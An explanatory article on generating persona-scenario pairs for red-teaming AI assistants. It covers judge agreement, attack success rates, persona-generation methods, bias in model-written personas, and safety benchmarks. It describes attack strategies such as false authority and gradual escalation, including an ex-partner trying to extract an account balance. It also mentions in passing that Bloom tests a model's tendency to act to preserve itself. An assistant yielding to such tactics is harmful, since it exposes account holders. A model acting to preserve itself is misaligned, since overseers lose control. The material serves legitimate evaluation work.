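# Automated generation of persona-scenario pairs for red-teaming AI systems

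## What a persona-scenario pair is

A persona-scenario pair joins a description of a person to a description of a situation. A language model plays that person in that situation while talking to another AI system, called the target, and testers check the conversation for harmful or unwanted behaviour. The method is a form of red-teaming, which means testing an AI system with inputs chosen to bring out such behaviour.

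Red-teaming began in military war games, where one team played the enemy to find weaknesses in a plan. Cybersecurity specialists adopted it for simulated break-ins, and AI developers then adopted it from them. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of 22 practitioners by Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, traces this history. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines artificial intelligence red-teaming broadly in its glossary as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University objects to using the term for all AI testing, because red-teaming is only one phase of testing.

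Much red-teaming is now automated. Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), and 190 of them used automated approaches. An automated attacker needs instructions, and a persona-scenario pair provides them by specifying who the attacker should play and in what situation.

### The parts of a test

Suppose a bank wants to test its customer-service assistant, a chatbot that can look up accounts, change contact details and start transfers. The assistant is the target. A persona describes the background, traits, goals and manner of speaking of a person who talks to it. A scenario describes the situation in which they talk, including the task, the setting, the tools the target can use and what is at stake. An attack strategy is a kind of approach that might make the target fail. The bank's testers write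 six personas, five scenarios and four strategies.

| Personas | Scenarios | Attack strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Retiree who banks only by phone | Locked out of the mobile app | Direct request |
| Newly arrived student | Disputed charge | Urgency |
| Hurried business owner | Change of address | False authority |
| Carer managing a relative's account | Large transfer | Gradual escalation |
| Ex-partner who knows the victim's details | Request for another person's balance | |
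| Scam victim | | |

Any entry in one column can be combined with any entry in the other two. Pairing each persona with each scenario gives 30 pairs, and using every strategy with every pair gives 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 combinations. Some are odd, such as a retiree who banks only by phone losing access to a mobile app. The combinations are also limited to the personas, scenarios and strategies the testers thought to list.

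In the direct request strategy, the person simply asks for what they want. Urgency means pressing the target to act before it checks anything, and false authority means claiming a role or permission the person does not have. Gradual escalation starts with something harmless and moves towards the real request in small steps. A strategy describes how the conversation unfolds, regardless of the person's motive. The hurried business owner, for example, presses for speed out of habit, but the assistant may still skip an identity check.

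The test also uses a language model, called the simulator, to act out the persona. A judge, which may be a language model or a person, decides whether the target failed.

### From generation to verdict

Bloom, an open-source tool from the AI company Anthropic, automates the whole sequence. A researcher describes one behaviour, such as a model's tendency to act to preserve itself. In the first stage, a language model expands the description into an account of what to measure and why. It then writes scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user, a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the target) and an environment for the interaction. In the third stage, a model plays the user and simulates the responses of any tools the target calls. Finally, a judge model scores each transcript. Because a Bloom scenario includes the simulated user, it corresponds to a whole persona-scenario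 pair.

At the bank, a test might pair the ex-partner with the request for another person's balance and use false authority as the strategy. A generating model writes the persona, a man who lived with the account holder for years, knows her date of birth and her first school, and wants to find out whether she can afford a lawyer. It also writes the scenario, including the bank's system prompt, an account-lookup tool and an invented account record. The testers set the failure condition in advance: the assistant fails if it reveals the balance, or any other detail of the account, to someone with no right to it.

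The simulator receives the persona, the scenario and the strategy, and opens the conversation. The target receives only the system prompt and the messages. It may ask a security question, which this caller can answer. The conversation continues until the target complies or the maximum length is reached. The judge then compares the transcript with the failure condition and returns a verdict.

The persona is hidden from the target, so a judge who sees only the transcript cannot always tell a failure from good service. For example, a carer who holds a power of attorney might ask for a relative's balance in much the same words as a carer without one, and the right response may be to give it once the assistant has confirmed the carer's authority.

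Judges also differ from one another. Anthropic's researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two scorers rank the transcripts in the same order and near 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86, GPT-5 0.47, and the weakest judge, GPT-OSS-120B, 0.23. The sample is small, and Anthropic's models came out ahead on a comparison with its own staff's scores. Still, the spread is wide enough that changing the judge could change many verdicts.

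### The attack success rate

The usual summary of a batch of tests is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as failures of the target. If the judge returns Jᵢ = 1 for a failure and Jᵢ = 0 otherwise, then over n attempts

attack success rate = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n.

Some judges give a score instead of a yes or no, so testers must choose a cut-off. Bloom counts conversations that score at least 7 out of 10.

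Success rates from different studies often measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that a rate estimates an underlying probability, which depends on the criteria for success, the distribution of attacks and the way testers combine repeated attempts. Combining attempts can change the rate substantially. If an attack works one time in ten, testers who try it once will record a success rate of about 10%. Testers who try it ten times against the same target, and count a success if any attempt works, will record 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

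The distribution of attacks depends on which personas are in the batch. Suppose the bank runs each of its 120 combinations once and the judge counts 18 failures, a rate of 15%. If all 18 occurred among the ex-partner's 20 combinations, the assistant failed 90% of the tests with that persona and none with the other five, a difference the overall rate doesn't show. Running the ex-partner's tests a second time, with the same results, would raise the overall rate to 26% even though the assistant hadn't changed.

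### Whom the persona describes

Personas come from product design. In *Ad-Hoc Personas & Empathetic Focus* (2004), Don Norman defines a persona as an artificial person invented to help a designer understand the people who will use a product. Designers at Apple were already using this method under another name in 1993, and the software designer Alan Cooper made it popular later in the decade. Cooper complained that programmers who design for "the user" redefine that vague figure to fit whatever they have built, which is harder to do with a named character who has fixed goals.

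Norman describes a workshop for a publisher of city guides in which the participants invented two couples. One was young, short of money and expecting a first child, and the other was retired and comfortably off. Both had to use the guide to buy a crib for the same baby. The couples went about it so differently that the exercise exposed deficiencies in the guide.

Security researchers applied the method to attackers. In *Here's Johnny* (2011), Atzeni, Cameroni and colleagues worried that designers defend against a stereotype, typically a super-hacker, and overlook the people who actually attack systems. For each persona, they collected 20 to 50 small facts from court records, a public classification of attackers and security experts' anecdotes, then grouped the facts into characters. The six personas included a maintenance worker with physical access to devices and a former employee whose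 login was still active. They left out government-backed hackers because reliable information about them was scarce. In later work (2017), a crowd wrote such characters, called *Personae Non Gratae*, for subjects including online banking.

An attacker persona wants the target to do something it should not. Personas of ordinary or vulnerable users have no such intention and are included in tests because they could be harmed. An early safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers, covered typical, malicious and vulnerable users (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, 2024). *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) generates personas of both expert red-teamers and regular users.

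The bank needs both attacker and ordinary-customer personas. The ex-partner is an attacker. The retiree, the student, the business owner and the carer are ordinary customers, each of whom could come to harm in a different way. The scam victim is harder to classify because she is vulnerable and means no harm, but the transfer she asks for benefits a criminal who may be coaching her on another line. A test with the student is still red-teaming, whatever the student intends, because the testers chose the input to expose a failure.

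A role that someone assigns to the target itself is separate from all these. Tseng, Huang and colleagues treat it as its own line of research in *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024), and *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that such a role can change how readily a model refuses requests.

### Why testers vary the person and the situation

Much red-teaming consists of little more than rewording harmful requests, which is easy but can reveal little new. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that BeaverTails, a widely used dataset with more than 100 labelled harmful actions, mostly restates the same action in different sentences. The 22 practitioners they interviewed tended to assess risk for a generic population without specifying "risk for whom", and often built scenarios without considering where people would use the system. Only three reported developing techniques for multi-turn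 conversations. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly criticises the search for flaws in single models for missing problems that arise between models, users and their surroundings.

In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues measured how much the safety of the same answer depends on who receives it. They put questions about health and personal finance to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without any information about who was asking. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A judge model rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then for a client from one of the profiles. Answers that scored 5 ("safe") for the generic user scored 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability and 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for those with high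 vulnerability.

A vulnerable person might mention the facts that matter, and the target could then adjust. The researchers tested this by adding one, three or five facts about the client to the question. They tried the facts that users said they would be most likely to disclose and those that professionals ranked as most relevant to safe advice, but neither set closed the gap. They did not check their judge against human ratings at scale, and they advise caution about the exact numbers, but the drop for highly vulnerable clients appeared with all three models and in both subjects. For a tester, this means giving the judge the persona as well as the transcript.

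*Safe for Whom?* concerns the harm that one answer can do to different people. The target may also answer different people differently. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models assigned lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgments to speakers of African-American English than to speakers of Standard American English. Testing with personas that don't specify how a person speaks would miss this kind of failure.

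Personas make it harder to compare chatbots. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a study of conversations about suicidal thoughts, tested every chatbot under the same conditions by using a scripted user with no age, history or circumstances, who turned down the suggestion of help in the same words every time. The researchers concede that simulated users with personas might draw out different behaviour. A persona can also be very thin. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026), a study of child safety, added a single line to each request stating that the user was a teen. The researchers then tried other descriptions on one small model, including a child, a thirteen-year-old and a high-school sophomore, and their main finding held for all of them. When a result is that stable, a more detailed persona may add little.

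Whatever the testers write also limits what they can find. Feffer and colleagues kept the attacking model and its method the same and changed only the instructions. Attack success rates were higher when the instructions included examples of harm and lower when they included explicit definitions of harm. They conclude that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. A list of personas is the same kind of instruction, so a bank that leaves ex-partners off its list is unlikely to find out what its assistant tells them.

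Testers describe people and situations separately, rather than as complete stories, because this takes less writing. The bank's 120 combinations need only fifteen short descriptions. John Pruitt and Jonathan Grudin give another reason in *Personas*, their account of three years' use of the method at Microsoft in the early 2000s. They call a well-made persona "generative" because people who know the character can project it into new situations, whereas a scenario "covers just what it covers". Their argument relies on people's ability to predict how someone familiar will behave. Testers have to check whether a language model can keep the retiree's character consistent when the scenario changes from a disputed charge to a large transfer.

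## Generating personas: typical users or the full range

The bank's testers wrote six personas by hand. To test with hundreds, they would have a language model write them, and would first need to decide what mix of people the set should contain. They could use density matching, which generates personas in the proportions of a real population, or support coverage, which generates personas that span the whole range of possible people, including rare ones. In statistics, the support of a distribution is the set of values that can occur, however rarely.

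Suppose the bank has four types of customer and a budget for 100 personas.

| Type of customer | Share of real customers | Matched set | Full-range set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable with the app | 60% | 60 | 25 |
| Prefers to phone | 30% | 30 | 25 |
| Manages someone else's account | 9.5% | 10 | 25 |
| Acting on a scammer's instructions | 0.5% | 0 | 25 |

Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, measures how far each persona set's mix of types is from the customers'. It is 0.5 percentage points for the matched set and 40 for the full-range set. But the matched set includes nobody acting on a scammer's instructions, so it covers only three of the four types.

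### Matching a population

Nemotron Personas, a collection of datasets from NVIDIA, is built for density matching. *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes four stages. First, the software draws a score from a bell curve for each of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Second, it draws age, education, occupation, marital status and location from a probabilistic graphical model, which represents how attributes depend on one another. NVIDIA fits this model to census tables and other official data. Third, a language model adds a cultural background, skills, goals and hobbies. Fourth, the language model writes nine short descriptions of the person, covering work, money, health and other parts of life.

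The graphical model is used because drawing each attribute separately produces nonsensical personas, such as NVIDIA's example of a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years. *MatrAIx* (2026), a project that links 1,290 attributes in a similar way, also notes that a set of personas can have the right number of people of each age and each level of education and still combine the two implausibly.

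NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) contains 6 million personas. By August 2026 the Nemotron-Personas collection had ten datasets, for regions with a combined population of about 2.4 billion (*NeMo Data Designer*, 2026).

How closely such a dataset matches a population depends on which population is chosen. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared a million Korean personas from the collection with official figures for sex, age group and province. The distance was 1.81 percentage points from the April 2026 resident register and 0.56 from the 2024 census of Korean nationals. Both are small compared with the 5.2 points that would have resulted from ignoring every link between the three attributes. But the register had changed by 1.6 points in the 15 months to April 2026, so a fixed dataset goes out of date. The bank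 would also have to choose between matching all its customers and matching those who use its assistant, since the two groups may differ.

### The case for the full range

Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, a paper from Google DeepMind, argue that stress tests need support coverage instead. Their argument has three premises:

1. Rare users cause many of the most serious failures.
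2. A sample that matches the population contains few rare users.
3. Testers can later reweight a set that spans the full range to match any population.

They offer no data for the claim that rare users cause many serious failures. Kempermann and colleagues' finding that the same advice is less safe for highly vulnerable people gives it some support, although vulnerable people are not always rare. Typical users can still account for more failures. Suppose the bank's assistant fails in 1% of conversations with app users and 60% of conversations with scam victims who are acting on the scammer's instructions. If a representative sample of 10,000 conversations includes 6,000 with app users and 50 with scam victims, the assistant fails 60 times with app users and 30 times with scam victims. The scam victims' failures do more harm in total only if each is more than twice as bad, which is likely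 if the app user gets a wrong answer about a fee and the scam victim loses a pension. Population share is a poor guide to the risk from attackers, because one ex-partner can try a hundred times.

A small matched sample can easily miss rare users. If a fraction p of customers belongs to some type, a random sample of n personas misses that type with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.005, a sample of 100 misses the scam victims 61% of the time, and the bank would need 598 personas for a 95% chance of including at least one. A very large dataset would include many of them, since 0.5% of 6 million is 30,000 people. But the bank would still have to find them, and NVIDIA's records describe jobs, health, hobbies and spending habits, not whether a person is taking instructions from a criminal.

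Reweighting works only under certain conditions. Each persona's result gets the weight

w = share of its type in the population / share of its type in the set.

In the full-range set, the weights are 2.4 for app users, 1.2 for those who prefer to phone, 0.38 for those managing someone else's account and 0.02 for scam victims. The matched set has no scam victims, so weighting can't add them. Uneven weights also reduce precision. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is about 54 here, so the 100 weighted personas estimate an overall failure rate about as precisely as 54 matched ones. Song and Hong could reweight the Korean dataset with almost no loss of precision, because each of its 204 combinations of sex, age group and province had at least 246 records and no weight fell outside 0.87 to 1.24. To estimate risk in real use with weights, the bank would also need the true share of each group,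 and it may not know how many of its customers are being scammed.

*Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on personality. The researchers built a pool of more than 160,000 personas from blogs, tweets and Reddit posts, and had language models answer a Big Five questionnaire as each persona. They kept the 70% whose answers were most under-represented relative to those of a million real respondents, then sampled from these to match the human distribution as closely as possible. Averaged over three models and four measures of distance, the error fell from 0.264 to 0.186. On three other psychological questionnaires, not used for the matching, it fell only from 0.239 to 0.226. Reweighting therefore mostly corrected the traits used for matching, which is a narrower result than matching "any population".

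### How Persona Generators work

Paglieri and colleagues search for a program that writes personas, rather than for the personas themselves. The program takes a context, such as users of food delivery apps in London, a few axes of diversity, such as budget and diet, and the number of personas wanted. The objective is

φ* = argmax over φ of E[ M( Ψ( G(c, D, N), I ) ) ].

The generator G has code φ and takes the context c, the axes D and the number of personas N. Ψ simulates each persona answering the questions I, and M measures how diverse the answers are. E averages over many questionnaires, so the search favours code that works in many contexts. Nobody knows the true range of human attitudes, so the researchers aim to cover the range of possible answers to each questionnaire.

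Gemini 2.5 Pro used four established psychological questionnaires as examples to write 50 new ones, on subjects including gig work in London, the morale of the Greek army at Troy and job losses from AI in 2035. Each new questionnaire typically has two or three axes, with statements that the persona rates on a five-point scale. The researchers used 40 for training and validation and kept ten for the final test.

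The generator works in two stages. First, a language model writes short persona descriptors one at a time, placing each persona on every axis. This stage determines how varied the set is. The model then expands all the descriptors into full personas in parallel, mainly to save time.

To score the result, Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model, plays each persona in Concordia, Google DeepMind's software for simulating people. For each statement, the model infers what kind of situation it is, what kind of person the persona is and what such a person would do. Concordia clears the persona's memory after each answer so that it doesn't influence the next. Averaging persona i's answers on each axis gives a point zᵢ in a space with one dimension per axis.

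Six measures describe how well the points fill this space. In the formulas, ‖a − b‖ is the straight-line distance between two points, and the uₘ are 10,000 random points in the space.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | share of the uₘ for which minᵢ ‖uₘ − zᵢ‖ ≤ r | How much of the space lies near some persona | Higher |
| Convex hull volume | volume of the smallest convex set containing z₁, …, z_N | How far the set extends | Higher |
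| Minimum pairwise distance | min ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ over all pairs i < j | Whether any two personas are near-duplicates | Higher |
| Mean pairwise distance | 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ over all pairs i < j | How spread out the personas are | Higher |
| Dispersion | maxₘ minᵢ ‖uₘ − zᵢ‖ | Radius of the largest empty region | Lower |
| KL divergence | Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)) | How far the personas' distribution P is from an even spread Q | Lower |

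The researchers set the radius r so that N evenly spread points would cover at least 99% of the space. They use several measures because a program that produces a poor set of personas can still score well on one of them. With two axes, for instance, four personas at the corners of the square give the largest possible convex hull but leave the middle empty.

The search used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model repeatedly edit code and keeps the versions that score best. The search began with three hand-written generators, including Concordia's own, which invents formative memories for each persona. Ten groups of programs evolved separately over 500 iterations. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the edits, and each candidate program wrote 25 personas per questionnaire. Within each group, AlphaEvolve kept the best program for each of the six measures, and about every hundred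 iterations it replaced the weakest groups with copies from the strongest. The search took about three days and 25 million calls to Gemma, but the finished programs need little compute to run.

The best programs ended up with similar designs. Most wrote personas in the first person and chose their positions on the axes by quasi-random sampling, which spaces points more evenly than purely random sampling does. They replaced childhood memories with beliefs and everyday decision rules, and added examples of how the person behaves in different situations.

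Paglieri and colleagues compared the evolved programs with four alternatives: a random draw from Nemotron Personas, Concordia's original generator, giving the simulator only a name, and Diversity Prompting. In Diversity Prompting, the strongest of the four, Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the same starting generator once, with the same goal. With 100 personas per context on the ten test questionnaires, the best evolved generator covered 59% of the answer space, Diversity Prompting 52%, Nemotron Personas 31% and names alone 23%. Diversity Prompting came closer to an even spread, with a KL divergence of 20.7 against 26.8 for the best evolved generator.

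### Comparison with human answers

A generator could raise these scores by inventing people unlike anyone real. To check for this, Paglieri and colleagues compared the answers of 100 personas from each method with those of 1,000 real people on the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire. Of the evolved generator's personas, 98% gave answers within the human range. Together they covered 62.9% of that range, against 54.1% for Diversity Prompting, 51.5% for Nemotron Personas and 28.1% for names alone. Real respondents held out of the comparison group covered 91.1%.

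Although the evolved set was built for range, it also matched the human distribution most closely, with a KL divergence of 0.99 against 3.00 for Nemotron Personas. NVIDIA matches its personas to census data, not to how people answer questionnaires. The personality scores in its pipeline do vary, but the variation may shrink when one model turns the scores into prose or when another plays the person, since language models tend to make every persona agreeable.

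These figures also limit the claim about reweighting. If a persona set leaves more than a third of the human range uncovered, reweighting cannot add the missing people.

Questionnaire answers are a proxy for behaviour, and the personas' descriptions may make varied answers easy to produce. For example, the description of one persona, a former electrician who lost his work to automation, rates his perception of AI as a threat at 0.91 and as an opportunity at 0.23. The questionnaire includes questions about both, so some of the measured diversity could come from the simulator repeating scores already in its instructions.

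Paglieri and colleagues checked behaviour more directly by having personas tell jokes and argue after a car crash. Personas from the other methods were mostly polite and cooperative, even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car. Some of the evolved personas lost their temper, and one pair quarrelled until they were ready to call the police. The researchers also compared the texts numerically and found more variety in those from the evolved personas, but they caution that such comparisons cannot easily separate differences in meaning from differences in style.

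### Finding problems in two products

Two further tests, both using invented products, come closer to what the bank needs. PlateMate is a food-delivery service that charges $140 a week for a seven-day meal plan with fixed delivery times. MoveMate is an AI assistant that proposes a standard plan for moving to London, with a flat at £1,800 a month. Each method supplied 25 personas, and Gemini 3.5 Flash simulated their reactions to the plans. A judge model listed the problems the personas raised, and the researchers combined these across methods into one list for each product. They ran each test ten times.

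| Source of personas | PlateMate: problems found | PlateMate: plausibility (of 5) | MoveMate: problems found | MoveMate: plausibility (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved generator | 76.9% | 4.68 | 78.9% | 4.85 |
| Diversity Prompting | 73.8% | 4.64 | 73.7% | 4.90 |
| Nemotron Personas | 70.5% | 4.71 | 53.5% | 4.82 |
| Concordia's generator | 61.7% | 4.65 | 68.9% | 4.83 |
| Name only | 15.7% | 4.96 | 46.9% | 4.82 |

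The evolved generator and Diversity Prompting nearly tied on PlateMate, where the gap was 3.1 percentage points and each figure had a standard error of 2.4. On MoveMate the gap was 5.2 points, with standard errors of about 2, so the advantage is more convincing but still modest. The single rewrite by Claude achieved about four fifths of the improvement over Concordia's generator on PlateMate and about half on MoveMate, so a tester who doesn't have three days for the search could start with that rewrite.

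Nemotron Personas did reasonably well on the food service and much worse on the move to London. Paglieri and colleagues attribute the worse result to using American personas for a British setting. The evolved personas raised problems that come from particular circumstances, such as too little room in a shared fridge, older customers who order by landline, or a deposit due before the first salary arrives.

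The name-only personas found the fewest PlateMate problems and scored highest on plausibility, both because they lacked detail. A simulator given only the name John has no shared fridge or tight budget on which to base an objection, so it produces a bland response that almost anyone might give, and the judge finds little in it implausible. A more specific persona raises more specific objections, any of which might seem unlikely. Testers can therefore use plausibility scores to rule out absurd personas but not to pick out useful ones, and filtering for the highest scores would tend to keep the name-only personas.

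The 76.9% is a share of the problems that at least one method found, not of everything wrong with PlateMate. The percentages also count every problem equally, whether minor or disastrous, so they don't test the claim about rare users and serious failures. And the problems are complaints about products, whereas a red-teamer at the bank is looking for a balance revealed to the wrong person.

Models also did most of the judging. Three models each rated between 93.0% and 99.2% of 1,000 evolved personas as realistic. The rejected personas included a medical student with the financial skills of a hedge-fund manager. If the judging models share the generator's biases about people, their high ratings are weak evidence that the personas are realistic. Paglieri and colleagues name human ratings of realism and diversity as a next step.

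### Choosing what varies

A generator can cover only the axes it is given. If the bank chose comfort with technology and trust in banks as its axes, the personas could cover both fully and still include no one who is being coached by a scammer or acting for a relative. Adding axes soon becomes impractical because, with five levels per axis, three axes give 125 combinations and ten give almost 10 million.

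Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *MetaPersona* that existing methods have no principled way to decide which attributes to include in a persona. They built a database of more than 11,000 studies of human subjects, which their system searches for attributes that matter to a given task and for the relationships between them. The choice of attributes then rests on evidence instead of a model's guess, though only for questions researchers have already studied.

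In *DEEPPERSONA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe each person in far more detail. They had a language model extract personal attributes from 62,224 question-and-answer pairs in chatbot conversations and arrange them in a tree with 8,496 entries. One branch runs from lifestyle to food preference to vegan.

DeepPersona first builds the core of a persona. It draws facts such as age, gender, occupation and location from tables, because a language model left to choose them defaults to the majority culture. It uses those facts to derive the persona's values, then its attitude to life, a few life events and finally its interests. It then samples further attributes from the tree according to how close in meaning they are to the core, taking five from the nearest third for every three from the middle and two from the farthest. The distant attributes are meant to prevent stereotypes. A language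 model fills in each attribute based on everything already written.

Wang and colleagues generated 100 simulated answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, for each of six countries. They compared these with real answers using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For the United States, the gap was 0.331 with DeepPersona, 0.365 with the earlier OpenCharacter method and 0.580 when the model simply played a citizen of the country. On a Big Five questionnaire, DeepPersona came closer than OpenCharacter to the shape of the human distribution, but its average answers were further off in all three countries tested.

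Quality peaked at 200 to 250 attributes per persona and fell at 300. The experiment measured how well a model tailored advice to the persona, so the best number for red-teaming may be different.

Adding model-written detail to personas can make a simulated population less accurate. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, simulated American presidential elections with personas that contained varying amounts of such detail. As the amount increased, the vote moved further left, until every state voted Democratic in the 2024 race. The vote also moved left in simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections, and when other models played the voters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) reports a Democratic lean in all nine states it covers. Drawing age and occupation from tables, as DeepPersona does,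 corrects only those attributes, and a language model still writes most of the rest.

### Who appears when a model chooses

In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) had models choose the demographics too. They gave five models 826 sets of answers to a short personality questionnaire and asked for a person to match each set, including age, gender, race, religion, politics and sexual orientation. They repeated this ten times per model, and each model's choices hardly varied between runs.

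| Model | Women | White | Heterosexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 89% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 99% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 99% | 99.98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The typical persona was about 30, lived in a large American city and had a professional job. None of the personas was Muslim or Jewish. Gender varied sharply between models, so changing the generating model could turn a set of mostly women into one of only men. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have different defaults. GPT-4o had simulated the questionnaire answers for a population modelled on 655 women and 171 men, with an average age of about 19. The five models were given only the answers, not these demographics, so they had little chance of reproducing that group. Even so, a set of only white men is a poor match for almost any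 population and covers very little of the range.

Amidei and colleagues then changed the answers to give the highest score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers know of no literature linking the trait to being LGBTQ+ and warn that the models may be treating these identities as pathological.

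This problem especially affects red-teamers because they often ask for hostile personas. If the bank asked one of these models for aggressive callers and nearly all of them were non-binary, it could not tell whether the assistant was failing because of the callers' aggression or their identity. Drawing the demographics from tables first and assigning hostility separately would let the testers compare callers who differ only in hostility or only in demographics.

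## Generating scenarios and joining them to personas

Each persona the bank's testers generate needs a situation in which to contact the assistant. The testers can write these scenarios by hand, build them from lists or have a language model write them whole. They also need a pairing rule to determine which personas go into which scenarios, and four such rules are common.

| Pairing rule | Input | Steps | Typical fault |
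|---|---|---|---|
| Cross everything | A list of personas and a list of scenarios | Place every persona in every scenario | Some pairs make no sense, and the number of tests multiplies |
| Draw independently | The same two lists, with a probability for each entry | Draw a persona, draw a scenario without regard to it, join them and repeat | Odd pairs still occur, and rare pairs may never come up |
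| Write one to suit the other | A finished persona or a finished scenario | Write the missing half around the finished one | People appear only in the situations the writer expects of them |
| Write both together | A description of the failure to look for | Write the person and the situation as one story | The writer's habits set the mix, and the two halves are hard to separate |

Crossing personas with scenarios, or drawing the two independently, allows any persona to be paired with any scenario, so testers can change the persona while keeping the scenario the same. Pairs written to fit each other are usually more coherent as stories, but harder to compare.

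### Crossing every persona with every scenario

The bank's 30 pairs came from crossing, which pairs every persona with every scenario. Crossing 100 personas with 50 scenarios would give 5,000 pairs, and trying four attack strategies on each would take 20,000 conversations. But because every persona gets the same scenarios, a difference in failure rates between the carer and the student can't come from one of them getting harder ones.

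MLCommons' AI Safety Benchmark v0.5, from 2024, was an early and incomplete attempt to cross personas with scenarios. It had one setting, an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, and used seven hazard categories, such as violent crimes and hate, in place of scenarios. Vidgen and colleagues' three personas included a malicious user, willing to harm others, and a vulnerable user, at risk of suicide or self-harm. Neither knew how to get around an AI system's safeguards. The benchmark covered 14 of the 21 possible combinations of persona and hazard category.

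| Persona | Categories filled | Prompts | Share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 7 of 7 | 5,040 | 11.7% |
| Malicious user | 6 of 7 | 36,960 | 85.8% |
| Vulnerable user | 1 of 7 | 1,090 | 2.5% |

People wrote 725 sentence fragments, each describing a hazardous activity or viewpoint, and software inserted them into 32 templates covering 13 types of interaction, such as asking for advice or announcing an intention. Of the 43,090 resulting prompts, 26,530 (62%) were hateful prompts from the malicious user, because extra templates repeated the same fragments for many groups of people.

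This imbalance affected the scores because the benchmark rated each hazard category by the percentage of its prompts that led to an unsafe response, regardless of persona. In the hate category, 97% of the prompts came from the malicious user. A chatbot that responded unsafely to all 720 of the typical user's prompts and to none of the malicious user's would have had an unsafe rate of only 2.6%.

Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that they missed some important combinations. They gave each prompt a single hazard category, for example, so none of the prompts about weapons of mass destruction involved terrorism. They also left out questions whose danger depends on who is asking. A question about which games teenage boys like could come from a parent buying a present or from a predator. Questions like this are good candidates for persona-scenario pairs, because the persona tells a judge who is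 asking when the prompt alone doesn't.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark's successor, has a fuller grid, with 12 hazard categories and two new personas, naive and knowledgeable. The naive user asks for hazardous material outright, while the knowledgeable user knows a little about AI safety and might give a misleading reason for asking. Either can be malicious or vulnerable, and there is no longer a typical user. The personas now differ in how they ask rather than in what they want, which makes them more like attack strategies than people.

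Three suppliers wrote the prompts under instructions to spread them evenly across hazards and personas. Developers practise on one set of 12,000, and MLCommons keeps another 12,000 confidential for official grades. Each set has 1,000 prompts per hazard, about 500 for each persona. The even spread prevents one combination from dominating the score. However, the score doesn't measure how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use, because some combinations are more common than others there.

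MLCommons has published AILuminate results for English and French. The benchmark tests one prompt and one response at a time, and neither persona represents an expert who adapts to the target's answers. A separate draft benchmark measures how much a system's safety declines when someone tries to bypass its safeguards.

### Drawing personas and scenarios independently

When the lists are too long to cross, testers can draw from them at random. If the draws are independent,

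P(persona and scenario) = P(persona) × P(scenario).

The testers can stop at any point and still have a fair sample of the full grid, but the sample will contain repeats and gaps. If all 30 of the bank's pairs are equally likely, 30 draws will include about 19 of them on average, and covering every pair will take about 120 draws. It will take more if the probabilities are unequal. If scam victims are 0.5% of the personas and large transfers are 10% of the scenarios, the two will be paired in one draw out of 2,000 on average, although a scam victim is much more likely than other customers to be making a large transfer.

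Independent drawing can also produce the scenarios themselves. Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *AART*, a paper from Google Research, build them from lists of a product's dimensions. Their method has four steps:

1. Developers choose the dimensions that matter for their product, and a language model expands each into a list.
2. People remove irrelevant entries and decide how many examples of each they want.
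3. A language model combines entries from the lists into a request to the target.
4. Developers check the mix, using labels that record which entries went into each request.

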